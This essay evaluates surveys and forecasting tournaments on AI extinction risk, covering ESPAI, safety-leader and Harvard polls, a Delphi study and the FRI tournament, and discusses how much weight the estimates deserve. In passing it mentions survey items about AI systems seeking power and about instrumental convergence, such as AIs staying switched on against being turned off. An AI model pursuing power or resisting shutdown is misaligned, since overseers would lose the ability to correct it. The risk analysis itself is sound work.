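That conclusion is slightly hard to reconcile with ESPAI. Someone who really gives extinction a 5 percent chance expects, on average, 0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million deaths. That is far more than anyone expects from fake videos, so extinction might seem likely to be her main worry. Perhaps people don't rank worries by expected deaths, and care more about harms they can already see or do something about. Or perhaps many respondents who answer 5 percent have never thought about it enough to feel worried. The UCL result therefore gives some reason to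 doubt how firmly researchers hold their estimates, but it doesn't provide a lower estimate.

### People who chose the subject

People who work on AI risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers do. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields who let the organisers share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The middle half of answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and the lowest was 5 percent, the same as the median among AI researchers.

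This question did not mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. It also didn't say how severe the disempowerment had to be. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. The closest ESPAI question is the 100-year one, which had a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent.

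People seldom spend a career on a danger they consider negligible, so one would expect a high median among safety leaders whether the danger is large or small. The median describes the views of the people who shape the field's priorities, but it is not independent confirmation that the risk is high.

The highest figures come from the audience at Harvard University in March 2026. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Their median was in the 40 to 60 percent band before the talk and in the 60 to 80 percent band afterwards. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers of any kind, and half worked outside academia.

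These respondents selected themselves, and they also answered a different question from ESPAI's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out futures in which governments step in. The answer scale had seven bands, five of them above 20 percent. The middle half of ESPAI's answers to the original question would have fallen almost entirely into the two lowest bands, labeled "very unlikely or impossible" and "unlikely". An unsure person who picked the middle of the scale would choose the 50 percent band, which the form described as roughly a coin flip.

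The audience's mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent after an event of about an hour. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their answer and none raised it. Soares is one of the study's two authors, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, though the poll was anonymous.

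### A catastrophe with a million deaths

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the most alarming numbers for the near future in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants worked on AI research, policy or risk management in 37 countries. From a list of 24 risks, they assessed those they knew about, dividing 100 percent among five levels of harm by 2030 for each. Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" result.

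This figure is twice ESPAI's 5 percent and covers only the next few years, but it refers to much less severe outcomes. "Catastrophic" in this study means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and the COVID-19 pandemic far exceeded both thresholds. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a trial run showed that some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. This broad definition helps to explain how false information, which is unlikely to cause extinction, could get a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe.

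The estimates for the 18 risks can't be added up either. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one of the risks leads to catastrophe, and they note that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" (21 percent) and "dangerous capabilities" (21.5 percent).

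Who took part also matters to this comparison. Some participants nominated themselves, and each expert rated only the risks in their own specialty, where concern may be highest. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

### How much is the people and how much the question

| People asked | Answers | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues, 2023 (ESPAI) | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 5%, mean 16% |
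| NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2019 | 373 | "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI | Median 2%, mean 7% |
| Greek AI association and most cited authors, 2013 | 55 | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | Means 6% and 8% |
| Attendees of philosophy and AGI conferences, 2012 | 115 | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | Means 18% and 24% |
| Language-technology researchers, 2022 | 327 | Catastrophe like nuclear war from AI decisions is plausible | 36% agree |
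| Authors of AI preprints, 2024 | 3,718 | The one thing that worries them most | 3% name existential risk |
| AI-safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | 89 | Extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies proceed unimpeded | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
| Experts on AI risks, late 2025 | 34 to 163 per risk | For example, over a million deaths by 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

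The poll of 2012 and 2013 best shows how results depend on who is surveyed, because all four groups answered the same question. The conference attendees' combined mean for "extremely bad" was about 22 percent, three times the other groups' 7 percent. Other comparisons are less direct but give similar ratios. The safety leaders' mean is 2.4 times the mean for ESPAI's 100-year question, and the Harvard audience's mean is about three times the mean for the general extinction question.

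Another question at the Harvard event, worded the same as in earlier polls, was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed, compared with about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 and 70 percent of American voters in 2023. Opinion may have changed since those polls, but who chose to attend must explain much of the gap of about 53 points between the two Harvard groups.

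A milder version of the same pattern exists among AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, much as in the 2023 ESPAI. Selection could also lower ESPAI's figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points out that career choice could bias AI researchers toward low estimates, since someone who thinks AI is likely to end in disaster has a reason not to build it.

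Wording has a smaller effect as long as the outcome stays close to extinction. In the 2023 ESPAI, the mean ranged from 9 to 19 percent depending on the wording, a factor of about two. Changing the outcome itself can affect estimates more than anything else. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths. Those tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, at least 28 times lower than 10 percent. Some of that gap comes from asking forecasters instead of risk specialists, but a threshold 800 times higher presumably accounts for most of it.

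This leaves few outside surveys that asked similar people a similar question to ESPAI's. The 2019 survey matches best, while those of the Greek association and the most cited authors in 2013 match more loosely. Respondents in each gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of 6 to 8 percent, somewhat below ESPAI's 14 percent in 2022 and 9 percent in 2023.

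## Deciding how much weight researchers' estimates deserve

ESPAI measures what AI researchers believe about extinction risk, but most people who quote it want to know the risk itself. Even if every researcher sincerely gave extinction a 5 percent chance, the actual risk could still be 0.01 percent or 40 percent.

Bayes' rule shows how the two are connected. Let "high" mean that advanced AI really is very dangerous and "low" that it isn't. After seeing the survey, a reader's odds on "high" should be

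odds after = odds before × P(answers | high)/P(answers | low).

If researchers would have given much the same answers whether or not the danger was real, for instance because they picked up a number from colleagues or the news, the survey is little or no evidence about the risk. If they were twice as likely to give those answers when the danger was real, a reader who started at 1 percent should move to about 2 percent. How far the survey should move a reader's estimate therefore depends on whether researchers can detect this kind of danger at all, which can't be determined by surveying more of them.

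### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes its respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", meaning that they may lack general forecasting skill and may know little about the non-technical factors that influence AI. The second gap matters a lot for estimates of extinction risk, which depends on governments, wars and competition between companies as well as algorithms.

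The paper also lists reasons to doubt its respondents' forecasts. Experts have a poor record of forecasting in their own fields, and changing the wording of questions about dates shifted the answers by decades. The respondents also disagree widely. On the general extinction question, the middle half of answers ran from about 1 to 20 percent, so many respondents must be wrong by a large factor, whatever the right number is.

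The paper's defence is that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. That depends on whether people make different mistakes. If each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the error of the average of n answers has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging 1,321 answers makes the typical error 36 times smaller if respondents' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only halves it if the correlation between their errors is 0.25. In the second case, another million respondents would hardly help. I expect AI researchers' errors about extinction to be strongly correlated, because they read the same papers and lack the same information about the future.

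### Numbers without a base rate or a tested model

Researchers can't estimate the risk of extinction from past cases, as insurers do with house fires, because there is no record of civilisations that built machines smarter than themselves. There is also no tested theory to use instead. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents analyse the risk carefully, and the survey doesn't require them to justify their predictions. Tim van Erven objected that the survey names no mechanism for extinction and is vague about what the AI could do and when.

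Van Erven's objection is only partly right, because other parts of the questionnaire cover mechanisms. In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. In one, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. In another, which 73 percent thought deserved substantial or extreme concern, dangerous groups use AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. Other respondents judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The only trait with a median answer below "even chance" was taking actions to attain power, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls key to a prominent argument for extinction-level danger. But respondents didn't have to connect these answers to a probability of extinction, so we can't check whether a respondent's 5 percent estimate follows from her other views.

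In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace agrees that trustworthy quantitative models, where they exist, would be better than guesses. Existing models tend to take their numbers from the same guesses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, splits the risk into four component probabilities, but fills them in with rough values that reproduce the totals given by well-known experts. Those totals, which the paper calls "guesstimates", range from zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100 percent (the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). A model like this can show which component probabilities would produce a total of 50 percent, but not whether that total is right.

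The missing base rate is as much a problem for people who answer zero. A sceptic can argue for starting with a low number because past predictions of doom have failed. I think that's reasonable, but it depends on judging which past predictions resemble this one.

Dietterich wants funders to pay for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Grace also prefers closer study to acting on the exact numbers, so the two disagree less than the article suggests. They mainly dispute whether rough numbers are worth publishing in the meantime.

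### Whether knowing the arguments changes the answer

Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. If better-informed researchers reliably gave lower or higher estimates, we could correct the survey's result in that direction. The ESPAI respondents who had thought most about these impacts gave somewhat higher estimates, but they may have thought about them more because they were already worried.

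Severin Field tried to separate these explanations in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors but also some doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and fellows of a safety programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements. Field did not ask for a probability of extinction, so his results are about attitudes.

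Many of the experts didn't know the basic ideas. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, but in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

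Experts who knew less were less worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others.

Some of the other links are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion (0.23 squared). A handful of safety researchers could have produced much of the correlation. There were probably seven of them, because their average scores on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics.

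The survey also included an experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on aligning AI with human values, the technologist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of years of familiarity.

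Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes further, citing him as having shown that disagreement about the risk results partly from differences in exposure to the arguments. His data don't establish that. People may learn the vocabulary because they are already worried, and the one test that could have ruled this out was inconclusive. Few ESPAI respondents had thought a great deal about the subject, which is a reason to give their estimates less weight, but we still don't know whether to adjust those estimates up or down.

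### Whether asking promotes the idea

Dietterich argues that putting extinction into a questionnaire inherently promotes the idea that AI might cause it. He also thinks almost any result could support alarming conclusions when the questions tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. He has a point about headlines, since a median of 1 percent would also have produced frightening ones, because a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is still terrible.

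Van Erven told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction is a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Grace replied that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She thinks the different worries together make a general case for caution. The same questionnaire also contains plenty of evidence for people who care more about present harms. In 2023, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario.

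Whether publicity about extinction does harm is a separate question from whether the estimates are accurate. The objection would bear on accuracy if mentioning extinction led people to give it a higher probability. A quarter of respondents put zero on "extremely bad" outcomes in 2022, so they clearly felt able to reject the suggestion, but the others may still have been influenced by it. A survey could test this by asking some respondents how likely AI is to *prevent* an extinction that would otherwise happen. If the median were also 5 percent, that would suggest people give about 5 percent to any dramatic possibility they are asked about.

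### Who runs the surveys and who pays for them

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that more and more people are reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation.

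Grace said this kind of criticism is hard to prevent. She pointed out that she has written at length on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, that she doesn't know what all her colleagues believe, and that opinion at AI Impacts is "more all over the place than people think".

Her other reply, that money for such surveys has been easy to find, addresses corruption, which was never very likely. Sincere bias is more plausible. People who think extinction is important will write questions about it and draw attention to the answers. They can't change the responses, but they do choose the questions, whom to invite and the headline. Of these, the headline is open to criticism, because AI Impacts left out "permanent disempowerment" when it presented the 2023 results to the press.

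Margaret Mitchell objected that the six venues do not include FAccT or AIES, which she calls the top venues for AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there may well have different priorities, though we don't know how they would answer the extinction questions.

The best way to address the affiliation objection would be for a team of sceptics to ask ESPAI's question themselves. If they got similar answers, it would hardly matter who had paid for ESPAI. The UCL researchers who criticised ESPAI were well placed to do this, but they asked people for their main worry, not a probability.

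### What happened when experts met forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with skilled forecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about events no more than two years away.

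*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the tournament's median estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on AI | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

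The AI experts' median is fairly close to ESPAI's 5 percent on the 100-year question, which also covers disempowerment and runs until 2123. These experts spent months in discussion, so hurried answers alone don't explain the ESPAI figure. But the interval for the AI experts is very wide, and they weren't a neutral panel. According to FRI's report, as quoted by a commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

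The superforecasters' median estimate was about an eighth of the AI experts'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that discussion over four months did not materially move either group, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. People reasoning by Bayes' rule would be expected to converge as they exchanged evidence. Karger and colleagues think the participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when forecasts can't be checked for decades. In support of this, the researchers found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated others' long-range AI forecasts.

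Some participants blamed the format. One who commented on the announcement had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects. Another commenter cited drop-out rates of 51 percent for the experts and 19 percent for the superforecasters. It is hard to say how much closer the two sides would have come if they had talked to each other.

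### How accurate the two groups turned out to be

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to what later happened on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

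| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Progress in language models lay behind all four of these results, so they are far from independent. If we count them as a single surprise, they are only about 3 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65. Either way, the experts were less wrong about the speed of AI.

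Across the whole set of questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The real amount was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

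Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. This is encouraging for surveys because it shows that pooling works on at least some questions, but even the pooled forecasts didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

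FRI, which now runs a regular panel of experts who forecast AI progress, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating that progress.

### Why short-run accuracy says little about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction, so we can't simply adopt their number. The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero.

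This may be partly because the participants were similarly skilled, and 38 questions are too few to rank them well. The kind of question also matters, because many asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen does well on these questions, and will keep doing well until something dramatic happens. The same forecaster would also give extinction a probability near zero.

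A further problem is that the benchmark results bear on only part of the estimate. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems,

P(extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction | powerful AI).

Faster progress is a reason to raise the first factor. A superforecaster at 0.38 percent who decides she was too sceptical about AI progress would have to multiply that factor by eight to reach the experts' 3 percent without changing the second. That is possible only if the first factor started below 13 percent. If she already thought powerful AI was more likely than that, she and the experts must also disagree about the second factor, which benchmark scores can't settle. Another comment on the announcement quotes a consistent finding that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators.

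Waiting won't help much either. A forecaster who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent gave survival a probability of 99.62 percent, and one who said 3 percent gave it 97 percent. The ratio is 1.03, so survival would be almost no evidence about which of them was right, and extinction would leave no one to compare the forecasts.

The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer will be further evidence of which group better understands the pace of AI. For now, the tournament is not a good reason to replace the researchers' 5 percent with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, or to dismiss the lower number because superforecasters don't build AI.

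### How far the surveys refute "nobody in AI is worried"

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace first defends the surveys by saying they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and she is right. In 2023, about 1,560 published researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation was unconcerned, those researchers would still make up more than 8 percent of the people AI Impacts reached.

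Researchers also express concern when the questions don't involve probabilities. Stuart Russell has described a problem that advanced AI may give you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 54 percent of those asked about this problem in 2023 called it either "very important" or among the most important in the field. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77 percent of those surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

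But people can take a risk seriously and still think that others exaggerate it. In Field's survey, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The two shares add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. In the 2023 ESPAI, 55 percent of the 671 people asked thought that concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents also did not generally think that Russell's problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The surveys therefore don't show that AI researchers endorse the public warnings.

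The refutation is some evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose a reader puts the risk at 2 percent before seeing any survey, and thinks researchers are equally likely to turn out to be worried or unworried. If learning that they were unworried would lower her estimate to 1 percent, learning that they are worried must raise it to 3 percent, because the two possible estimates must average out to her original 2 percent. Someone who would have found the researchers' calm reassuring can't consistently treat their worry as irrelevant. A reader who already expected them to be worried has much less reason to change her estimate.
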